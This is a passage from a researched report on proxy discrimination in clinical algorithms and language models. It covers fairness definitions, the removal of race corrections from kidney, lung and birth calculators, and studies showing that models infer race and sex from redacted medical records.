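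It fails, though, only if the analyst has already labeled the phrase a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues accept any consequence of the protected attribute as a candidate and leave the choice to the analyst. They also describe the opposite presumption, under which every influence of race is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable," a factor the analyst accepts as legitimate. Their example is Berkeley admissions, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better than men. An analyst who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable sees no discrimination there. Likewise, "frequent visitor" might be a fair record of a chronic illness or an expression of a nurse's irritation, and no formula can determine which.

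Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, one cannot tell from observed data alone whether discrimination remains after allowing for legitimate reasons, because two different causal processes can produce identical data. A hospital with perfect records of its 5-point gap could still need an experiment, or some assumptions, to explain it.

Kusner and colleagues' *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) is about individuals. In the form that *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives, a model is counterfactually fair if

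Pr(Ŷₐ(U) = y | x, a) = Pr(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | x, a)

for every possible answer y and every alternative a′. Here a is the patient's actual race, a′ is another race, and x is everything else on record about the patient. U stands for background factors that neither race nor the recorded facts caused. Ŷₐ′(U) is the answer the model would have given if the same person had been of race a′. The two sides should match.

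Counterfactual fairness requires more than swapping a label, because if a Black patient had been White, the nurse might never have written "frequent visitor." Suppose race explains the whole difference in how often the phrase appears. Then of every 30 Black patients with the phrase, 10 would still have had it if they had been White and 20 would not. A Black patient with the phrase has a 45% chance of the lower level. If the patient had been White, the chance would have been about 28% (one-third of 45% plus two-thirds of 20%). The model is therefore counterfactually unfair to these patients by 17 percentage points, even though swapping the label had no effect.

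The 17 points depend entirely on the assumption about why nurses write the phrase, and nobody can observe the same patient as a member of another race. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models by arguing that they at least make such assumptions explicit. A hospital that used this definition would have to defend both its test results and a theory of how race affects its notes.

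### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law there, see a more basic problem than missing evidence. They argue that race and sex are not separate traits, so an experimenter cannot change one and leave the rest of the person the same. In their view, being Black in the United States partly *consists* of a social position, including where people tend to live and how institutions treat them. If an experimenter holds all of that fixed and changes only "race," it is unclear what has changed.

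An auditor who changes "woman" to "man" in a note about abdominal pain must decide what to do with a past hysterectomy. If the auditor leaves it in, most readers will think the note contains a mistake, but taking it out changes the medical facts. The problem is subtler with race. Changing "Black" to "White" in Keisha Washington's note does not produce a typical White patient with flank pain.

The usual reply is that an experimenter only needs to change the race that the decision-maker perceives, not the patient's actual race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what a person perceives when they perceive race. If perceiving a patient's race includes perceiving their social position, the experimenter still has not isolated a single factor.

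Gamal (2026) makes a similar point using legal history in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*. In the early 1920s, when US law limited naturalization mostly to White people, a federal court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu" born in Amritsar was White. The judges were using caste, ancestry and birthplace to decide the man's race. Gamal argues that statistical methods for removing race from a model's inputs wrongly assume that race exists separately from the facts officials have used to assign it. Courts have also been inconsistent about which facts are proxies for race. They have accepted location and ancestry but rejected some hairstyles closely associated with Black people. Gamal concludes that defining a racial proxy is a political choice, which programmers now often make without saying so.

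Kilbertus and colleagues agree that interventions on race itself are hard even to conceptualize, so they intervene on proxies such as names. An auditor can easily do this with a language model because all its information about the patient is text, which anyone can edit. Comparing the model's outputs before and after an edit shows the effect of those words on that model. If adding "frequent visitor" moves a patient down the queue, the hospital can act on the finding without a theory of race.

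The objection still means that an auditor cannot call the effect of changing one word "the effect of race," or calculate that effect by adding up the effects of several words. A model that ignores the word "Black" has passed a test of that word only. But if that word alone does lower a patient's priority, the hospital would still need a medical reason for the difference, despite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument.

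### Why deleting race fails, and why correcting for it secretly does too

Deleting the stated race would leave the 5-point gap in the triage example unchanged, because the model never responded to stated race. If the hospital also stopped recording race, it could no longer measure the gap.

Prince and Schwarcz explain why deletion can fail even when a model *did* use the attribute. A predictive model searches its training data for anything that improves its predictions. If race or sex improves them and the developer withholds it, the model will use whatever carries the same information, and deleting the obvious substitutes leads it to less obvious ones. They distinguish three situations:

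- **Causal.** The attribute itself brings about the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is their example. A model denied the test result could use family history, or visits to a support group's website.
- **Opaque.** The attribute stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
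- **Indirect.** The attribute stands in for something measurable that the model wasn't given, as sex might stand in for height in a job that requires tall people.

They think substitution is almost inevitable in the causal and opaque cases but only possible in the indirect one, where supplying the missing fact can stop it. In medicine, if "frequent visitor" is standing in for a chronic illness, adding the diagnosis to the note may help more than deleting words from it.

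Medical records may not contain enough information to reconstruct a patient's race. Cheng found in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* that extra electronic health information added little about race and ethnicity, which weakens the claim that other data will inevitably substitute for race.

The argument also fits language models imperfectly. Prince and Schwarcz had in mind an insurer that trains a model on claims data with the forbidden column removed. Developers of general-purpose models don't remove race from the training text, so training does not require those models to find substitutes for it. A hospital that deletes "Black woman" from a prompt withholds the information only when it uses the model, which has already learned what names and phrases suggest. If the hospital also trains the model on its own records with race removed, it is in the same position as the insurer.

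Some developers let the learning algorithm use the protected attribute during training, to make results more equal across groups, but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argued in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018) that if other facts reveal the attribute, the finished model still treats groups differently, which these methods were meant to avoid, and does so less openly and with errors. In their hiring illustration, past employers chose people by experience, and women had less of it. A model trained to equalize hiring without being given applicants' sex starts to favor long hair, which helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. They argued that using the attribute openly, for instance through different cut-offs for each group, reduces a disparity with less loss of accuracy and without these side effects.

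That advice is legally dangerous for a US hospital when the attribute is race, given HHS's current position on racial balancing. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* explains that avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring the attribute, while avoiding disparate impact means considering it. Cofone proposes altering the data before the algorithm receives them.

The dilemma is less severe when a gap arises because the model gives a cue too much weight. Suppose doctors find that only 10 of the phrase's 25 points reflect a real difference in urgency. The hospital could reduce the phrase's effect to 10 points for every patient, which would cut the racial gap from 5 points to 2 without adjusting for race. The hospital would need race data to find the problem, but not to run the repaired model.

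### Applying the definitions to a language model

Datta and colleagues' method searches a program one component at a time, and they built it for models with readable components, such as decision trees and regressions. A language model's weights are not readable in this way, so the search has no practical list of components to check. Their proof also implies that tests from outside the model will miss some proxies. Methods for examining a model's internal activity are meant to fill this gap.

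The causal definition carries over much better. Tschantz points out that when someone controls every input to a model, observing an input is the same as setting it by hand. An auditor with access to the full deployed configuration has this control, and can estimate the effect of "frequent visitor" by running the same notes with and without the phrase, enough times to account for the noise floor. Tschantz also notes that an input can change *which* people get an answer without changing *how many* do, so an auditor should compare overall rates as well as changes in individual answers.

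An audit that edits only one phrase can still underestimate that phrase's effect. If nurses take a shorter history from patients they regard as frequent visitors, part of the harm comes from what the rest of the note leaves out, and deleting the phrase won't restore the missing details. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition is meant to include such knock-on effects, but an auditor who holds the rest of the note fixed excludes them.

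The hospital can measure association by counting how often a phrase appears in its own records for each group. It should not use a figure from elsewhere, because correlations can vary by place. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta, and nursing slang may vary just as much between emergency departments.

An auditor can multiply the two measurements to decide roughly which phrases to look at first. "Frequent visitor" contributes 25 × 0.20, or 5 points, to the gap. A phrase with twice the effect that appears in 3% of one group's notes and 2% of the other's contributes half a point. This assumes that a phrase has the same effect in both groups and doesn't interact with other phrases, which the auditor would have to check.

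Tschantz also describes studies that tested why a suspected proxy had an effect by building a statistical model with and without the protected attribute. If the weight on the proxy fell once the attribute was available, the proxy had probably been standing in for it. A hospital can't rebuild a commercial language model, but it can compare the phrase's effect in notes that state the patient's race and notes that don't. In the triage example, the effect is 25 points even when the note lists the patient as "White," so the model is probably not using the phrase to infer race and may instead have learned to take such patients less seriously. Prince and Schwarcz might not call that proxy discrimination, but it is still proxy reliance if the effect is larger than the phrase's information about the patient's condition would justify.

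A recent proposal from law avoids the search for components by looking only at results. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 essay that expressly covers language models, would presume discrimination when a model's output reveals too much about a protected attribute. The measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

X is the protected attribute, Y is the model's output, p(x, y) is the share of people with attribute x and output y, and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is 0 bits if the output gives no information about the attribute. With two equal groups and two possible outputs, 1 bit means the attribute can be determined from the output. Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. It scores 0.278 bits, well above the 0.1 bits that Swisher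 suggests as a possible ceiling.

The triage model scores about 0.002 bits. At the same overall rate of lower triage levels, the gap would have to reach roughly 31 points for the score to reach 0.1. A ceiling that might suit hiring would allow differences that no hospital should accept in an emergency department. The score also does not account for medical need, so a model that rightly treats chest pain as more urgent in older patients will reveal something about age. Swisher would let an organization exceed the ceiling if it had a compelling reason and proof that a less discriminatory design would not work. For language models, Swisher also says an assessment should sample the prompts people use or are likely to use, since wording can introduce discrimination by itself.

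In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan proposes legal caps on "proxy power" and a comparative standard. As Swisher describes it, that standard favors the available tool with the least total proxy power. A hospital choosing between two models could use the comparison without first setting a cap, provided it also checked that the model with less proxy power recognized seriously ill patients at least as well as the other.

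## What happened when medicine removed race from its formulas

Between 2020 and 2023, several medical specialties removed race from formulas that had openly used it for years. These formulas had included a race correction, a term that changed the result according to the patient's recorded race. The removals show what happens when doctors find a protected attribute in a clinical tool, take it out, and measure the consequences.

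Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones drew wide attention to race correction in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), which listed more than a dozen tools that adjusted for race, in fields from cardiology to obstetrics. Many of the corrections steered care away from Black patients. Vyas and her colleagues wanted doctors to ask of each correction whether the evidence was sound, whether the racial difference had a plausible cause, and whether the correction would narrow or widen health inequities. A growing number of specialties and institutions have since moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

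### The kidney multiplier

Doctors measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the milliliters of blood the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine. For a patient whose creatinine is above the normal range, the 2009 equation, known as CKD-EPI, was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

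where κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The older four-input formula, known as MDRD, had a larger multiplier of 1.212.

Researchers derived these multipliers from patients whose GFR they had measured directly. At the same creatinine level, the Black patients filtered more blood on average. The usual explanation was that Black Americans had more muscle, which produces creatinine, but *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes this as conjecture. Some of the studies behind the 1999 adjustment included few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

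The multiplier mattered most near a cut-off. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time for a donated kidney when GFR falls to 20. Consider a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6:

| Equation | Race multiplier | Estimate if he is White | Estimate if he is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 1.212 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 1.159 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
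| CKD-EPI 2021 | none | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Under either of the older equations, the White man is already accumulating time but the Black man, whose blood tests are identical, is not. Under the 2009 equation, the White man would have qualified at a creatinine of about 3.4, while the Black man would have to reach about 3.8. If the Black man's estimate without the multiplier was falling by 3 points a year, the multiplier would delay his qualifying by about 11 months.

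The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the question in July 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the options on criteria including accuracy, ease of adoption and consequences for care. It then recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to the new race-free equation.

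The new equation's developers refitted the whole formula to data from Black and non-Black patients without using race as a variable, rather than just deleting the multiplier. Its estimates therefore fall between the two that the old equation gave. The White man in the example now has a higher estimate than before and has to reach a creatinine of about 3.6 to qualify. Removing race helped Black patients near the cut-off qualify sooner and delayed some White patients.

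The 2021 equation also changed the direction of the error for Black participants. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, reported that the 2009 version had overestimated their GFR by a median of 3.7 points, while the new one underestimates it by 3.6. For everyone else, the overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9 points. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts this with work by Hsu and colleagues, who found larger errors after dropping race and could not explain them by other known influences on creatinine. Both groups agreed that a better solution was to use equations based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which were about equally accurate across races without a race term.

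Underestimating kidney function is probably the safer error for a patient who needs a referral or a transplant, but it can be the worse one for a patient who needs a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organizations were still urging the country to use race-free estimates in medication decisions. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

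Recent European studies suggest that the choice of equation affects diagnosis less than the average estimates imply, but also that removing race did not fix the test. The HELIUS study compared the equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Average estimates for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants were 3 to 5 points higher than for people of non-African descent with the 2009 version, and roughly 9 to 10 points lower with the race-free version. Yet *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that the two versions agreed on whether a person had chronic kidney disease about 99% of the time. This is presumably because few participants were close to a cut-off.

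A UK study, *Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups*, compared five creatinine equations with directly measured GFR. International guidelines call for at least 80% of estimates to fall within 30% of the measured value, and the 2021 equation missed that target in every ethnic group. All five equations performed worst for South Asian patients, who had received little attention in the American debate over a single multiplier for Black patients.

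### Giving back lost waiting time

The US transplant network changed the formula and also acted to restore lost waiting time, as Poff (2025) describes in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*. In July 2022 it barred transplant programs from using race-adjusted estimates for its purposes. From January 2023 it gave them a year to review their waiting lists, find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and apply to have the lost time credited. Programs must still check every new candidate.

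Researchers led by Rohan Khazanchi studied 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received waiting-time credit by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years per recipient. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.10 a month, but so did the rate for everyone else, so the policy probably did not cause the decline.

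During the study, 7,484 of the credited patients (about 35%) received a kidney. Many of them would have received one anyway, so the policy caused fewer than 7,484 transplants.

A commentary published with the study took the results as a sign that helping Black patients had not harmed others, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Black patients benefited. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list moves someone else down. If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for another candidate, the rate among the other candidates, a much larger group, would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The researchers estimated a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. The total number of transplants was growing at the time, which may have hidden a small loss.

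Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had never had a blood test before their kidneys failed, so there was nothing to correct. Others had been tested, but nobody could find the results. At the hospital described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible for review, 109 received credit, and 104 had no usable laboratory record. Jesse Schold studied the first year nationally and found wide variation between transplant centers. In Glasgow's *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (2026), Schold says that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results to submit. The remedy for racial bias may therefore have favored better-off Black patients.

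### The lawsuits

Most of the known litigation is about the old multiplier, not its removal. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's Title VI suit go ahead against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that has long run the transplant network, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. The same month, a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether a similar suit against UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai could proceed as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

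UNOS has argued in its defense that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Hospitals could say that they used the equation their profession recommended. A similar dispute could arise over a language model, with the hospital blaming the developer and the developer blaming the hospital's prompt.

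Opposition from the other side has so far been less direct. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued HHS for records and accused it of planning to allocate organs by race, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden*. The Federalist (2026) reported that a federal payment rule that took effect in July 2026 includes a statement that transplant decisions should not be based on race. Neither the lawsuit nor the rule directly challenges the waiting-time credit.

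The credit could be vulnerable because only candidates registered as Black can get it. Its defenders can reasonably answer that the multiplier inflated only Black patients' results and that each applicant needs laboratory evidence of the delay. The policy restores time an individual lost rather than giving a bonus to a group, but no one could have designed it without using race.

### Lung function and birth after cesarean

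In a spirometry test, a patient blows into a tube and the software compares the volume of air with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. For decades the expected amount also depended on race. Suppose a Black man blows out 3.0 liters and the norm for a White man of his size is 4.0. His result is 75% of that norm, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. A 15% correction for race lowers the norm to 3.4 liters and raises his result to 88%, which looks healthy.

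The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), which publishes the most widely used norms, has since produced a race-neutral set. This set averages across populations, weighting each equally, so the new norm generally falls between the old ones for Black and White patients. The American Thoracic Society recommended the change in 2023.

In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), Diao and colleagues applied norms with and without race adjustment to survey and patient data. They estimated that removing race could change whether 12.5 million Americans are considered to have impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment in which the lungs hold too little air but the airways are not blocked would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for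 White veterans. The two sets of norms predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well.

These are projections, and they assume that doctors and agencies apply the new norms mechanically. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* compared the race-specific and race-neutral GLI equations using records from about 9,000 patients. The two equations gave different answers for 13% of Black patients about whether they had the pattern that suggests small lungs, but for only 1–3% about whether they had blocked airways.

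A lower lung-test score helps a patient who needs a diagnosis or a disability payment, but it can hurt someone who wants to be a firefighter or make a cancer patient look too frail to have part of a lung removed. Hospitals have been slow to switch to formulas without race. The Digital Medicine Society reports that in a coalition working to end race corrections, five of the eight institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024.

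A calculator published in 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a previous cesarean. It gave a 75% chance to a White 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal birth, and a first cesarean for a reason unlikely to recur. It gave a Black or Hispanic woman with the same characteristics a 60% chance. Some clinicians treated 60% as the minimum for attempting a vaginal birth, so the adjustment for race and ethnicity could make a woman more likely to agree to another cesarean. A 2021 revision dropped race and ethnicity.

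The coalition's hospitals found that their staff hardly used this calculator, but race still often influenced how staff counseled women about labor. Deleting a term from a formula can't change that habit, which leaves traces in clinical notes that a language model may read.

### What replaced race

The revised birth calculator has a new input, chronic high blood pressure that requires treatment. The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association published in 2023 to estimate the risk of heart disease, leave out race but let a doctor add the patient's zip code. The software converts the zip code into a deprivation index based on census figures such as poverty, education, crowded housing and car ownership. Black Americans are more likely to have high blood pressure and to live in deprived neighborhoods, so a skeptic might suspect that these inputs act as proxies for race.

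It can help to apply Prince and Schwarcz's test, which checks whether a factor still predicts the outcome within each racial group. High blood pressure has a good chance of passing. It is a diagnosis that can complicate labor, and White and Black women who have it get the same deduction. The outcome itself is open to doubt, because a "failed" vaginal birth often means that a doctor decided to operate. If doctors are quicker to operate on women with high blood pressure, or on Black women, the calculator is partly predicting doctors' behavior, and a within-group test would not reveal that.

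The deprivation index is less directly tied to the patient's body. Zip codes are a standard example of a proxy for race, and a wealthy person in a poor neighborhood gets the neighborhood's score. Still, if poverty and poor housing partly explain why Black Americans have more heart disease, the index measures those causes more directly than race does. It raises the estimated risk for a White patient in a poor neighborhood but not for a Black patient in a rich suburb.

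KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that the heart-risk calculator PREVENT replaces gave many Black patients a higher risk estimate than others with the same test results, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Taking race out of the formula removes that extra reason to treat. The deprivation index can restore it for patients in poor areas, where untreated risk may do the most harm.

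The two substitutes for race, high blood pressure and zip code, look more like improved measures than like proxies for race, though the case for high blood pressure is stronger. The nondiscrimination rule also treats them more leniently than the race variables they replaced, because a zip code is at most an indirect measure of race.

### When dropping race makes predictions worse

The best argument against removing race everywhere is that other information in the record may be less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, tested this with family history of colorectal cancer in a study of 77,836 adults, recruited mainly at community health centers in the southeastern United States. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop the cancer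 over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they didn't know. The lack of a recorded family history is less reassuring if the patient's relatives never had access to a doctor who could have diagnosed them.

In the data, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants and made no detectable difference for Black participants. A model without race applied the same 26% increase to both groups, so it underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight on family history differ by race, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. If doctors used the model to choose whom to screen, removing race would lead them to screen fewer Black patients.

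The model's ability to rank patients barely improved. The chance that it would score a Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 60.8% to 61.1%. Race mainly corrected the overall level of predicted risk for each group.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. They built models to predict who would relapse and so need closer follow-up. At a cut-off of 5% risk, the model without race missed 3.1% of relapses among White patients, 8.3% among Black patients, 10.0% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 12.0% among Hispanic patients. Adding race changed these figures to 7.9%, 7.0%, 1.6% and 9.2%, respectively.

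Khor and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that simply omitting race can make predictions worse for minority patients. The overall share of missed relapses barely changed (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it), so adding race mostly shifted the misses from minority patients to White patients. About 76 Black patients relapsed within three years, so the drop in their missed relapses from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to roughly one person. Adding race also raised the false alarm rate from 64.4% to 81.9% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients who did not relapse. On a measure that weighs relapses caught against unnecessary tests, Black patients did slightly better without race in the model (72.5% of the maximum possible benefit, against 70.9%). For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely beat all four models they tested.

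More elaborate uses of race did not help. Separate models for each racial group ranked patients less accurately, most of all for the minority groups, which had fewer patients to learn from.

Those who favor removal reply that race is a poor stand-in for something a hospital could measure. In the family history example, clinicians could ask better questions, and Zink and colleagues agree that medicine should aim for better data instead of permanently adjusting for bad data. Cystatin C is the most persuasive precedent, because it made the kidney multiplier unnecessary. But such a replacement isn't always available. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2023) lists finding the data to build alternatives among the main obstacles to change.

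Supporters of removal also point out that statistical accuracy was not the only issue. The kidney multiplier fit its developers' data but still kept people off the transplant list. The third question in *Hidden in Plain Sight* is whether a race correction narrows or widens inequities. The kidney multiplier widens them, while a race term that gets more Black patients screened for cancer narrows them. A blanket ban on race would treat both cases the same way, and so would a general permission to use it.

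A hospital that deletes race from the notes it sends to a language model faces the same problem. The model may treat "no family history of cancer" as equally strong evidence of low risk for every patient. Testing whether its answers change with race would miss this error because the answers would be identical. Finding it requires comparing the answers with what later happened to patients.

### The old formulas in language models

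The chatbots that Omiye and colleagues tested in 2023 repeated race-based formulas inconsistently. GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT sometimes defended the kidney multiplier with the old claim about muscle mass. Google's Bard responded to a question about how to "estimate" kidney function but not to the same question with "calculate." Some chatbots invented equations. The researchers ran each question five times, and problems often appeared in only some of the runs, so a hospital learns little from asking a question once and getting a good answer.

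The models' accuracy varied by topic. All of them correctly rejected the idea that White people have larger brains, and GPT-4 was right every time about pain thresholds. Yet all of them repeated a false claim that Black and White skin differ in thickness. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human graders may have corrected the best-known racist claims during post-training. If so, obscure race-based formulas are the most likely to persist, and an auditor should not assume that a model has stopped using them because it answers well on notorious topics.

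Han and colleagues found in 2026 that two of three models still applied a sizable racial multiplier. They asked the models for estimates rather than an explanation of the method, which is closer to how a hospital would use a model. A model might describe the 2021 equation correctly and still produce numbers that follow the older one. It is not known whether the models released in 2026 do this, but a hospital can check its own.

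Because the formulas are public, auditors can compare a model's answers with them to identify which one it follows. For Keisha Washington, a 58-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.3, the 2021 equation gives an estimate of 48. The 2009 equation gives 52 with the multiplier, and MDRD gives 51. One answer isn't enough to identify the formula, since language models also make arithmetic mistakes, but answers for a few hundred invented patients would be. If the model follows an old formula, the simplest fix is to have ordinary software calculate the estimate and give the model the result.

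That approach works only for a rule that someone wrote down. The kidney multiplier appeared in journals, and many laboratories printed two results on the same report, one labeled for African American patients. Even such a visible rule lasted more than 20 years, so finding a racial rule does not guarantee that anyone will remove it. When doctors finally rejected the multiplier, a committee could replace the equation. But a language model may have learned a tendency from clinical writing that no journal ever published as a formula, such as discouraging Black women from attempting a vaginal birth. An update from the developer could remove or restore this tendency without anyone at the hospital being told.

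Past harm from a language model would also be harder to repair. Transplant programs could recalculate a patient's kidney function from a ten-year-old blood test because they knew the old formula, and even then many patients missed out because their test results were gone. A hospital that discovered in 2030 that its triage model had been giving Black patients lower priority would need the original prompts, the model's answers and the version that produced them. If the hospital had not saved the prompts and answers, or if the developer had retired that version, it might never find out which patients had waited too long.

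## Whether models can infer protected attributes from records that do not state them

Deleting a patient's race from the notes may not stop a language model from using it, because the rest of the record may still indicate it. Researchers measure how much information remains by removing an attribute, using software to predict it from the rest of the record, and comparing the predictions with the race or sex on file. Accurate predictions show that the information is still in the record.

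### Nurses' notes with race removed

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from nurses' notes. The notes were about roughly 58,000 Black and White patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia in New York. Before training, the researchers deleted words such as "Black," "African-American" and "Caucasian," and from the Columbia notes they also deleted neighborhoods and area codes that pointed to race.

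Adam and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier rates a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random White patient. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best classifier scored 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes. When they removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the score fell only to 0.73, so a hospital could not remove the information by deleting a short list of words.

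Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers concluded that physicians could not tell if a model was relying on race. But they had picked four notes that their model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten. The classifier that scored 0.83 had also read all the notes from each patient's stay. The study therefore doesn't show that a model would beat physicians on the same material.

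### X-rays and other images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports even higher scores for predicting race from medical images, which have no text to redact. Its models predicted self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91–0.99 from X-rays, 0.87–0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot see race in such images.

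The obvious explanations accounted for little of this accuracy. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Models could usually predict race almost as well from one-ninth of a chest X-ray as from the whole image. The preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) also reported an AUC of 0.86 for predicting race from the internal features of a network trained only to detect disease.

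Other teams have had less success predicting race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays in which the model scored 0.66, and suggest that the way it was trained may have hurt its performance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but did poorly on race, and that the race predictions did not generalize well to another institution. The paper attributed the race predictions to known differences between patient groups rather than to anything visible about race itself.

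General-purpose models seem much worse than specially trained ones at inferring protected attributes from records that do not state them. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, five models from early 2026 predicted patients' sex from wrist X-rays with 43.6% to 64.4% accuracy. Answering "male" every time would have scored 56%, and with only 50 X-rays, even the best result could be luck. A hospital therefore can't assume that its chatbot can infer what a trained classifier can.

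### What language models can infer from text

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes such as age and location from people's online posts, often even after anonymization software had processed the text. A name alone can be enough to infer race. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models names from Florida and North Carolina voter files, which record self-reported race. Their accuracy reached 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines surname and address.

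Hospitals have software that removes names and addresses from patient notes, because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets them share notes after removing 18 types of identifier. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model could still infer from notes cleaned this way, using 222,949 notes from NYU Langone in New York. A small language model they trained on the cleaned notes identified patients' sex more than 99.7% of the time. This isn't surprising, because sex is not on HIPAA's list and words like "she" can stay in the notes.

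The result for neighborhood is more informative because addresses are on the list of identifiers to remove. Jiang and colleagues' model predicted which part of New York a patient lived in with an AUC of 0.83 from the original notes and 0.78 from the cleaned ones. Predictions from the diagnosis alone had an AUC of 0.59. The model also predicted insurance type and whether the patient's area was rich or poor better than chance, and training on 1,000 notes was enough to beat chance on every attribute tested. They did not test race, disability or age.

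In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) also replaced gendered words such as "he" and "wife" with neutral ones. They asked GPT-4o-mini to guess the patient's sex in 1,249 descriptions from medical exam questions. The replacements lowered the AUC from 0.89 to about 0.73, so the model kept roughly 60% of its advantage over chance.

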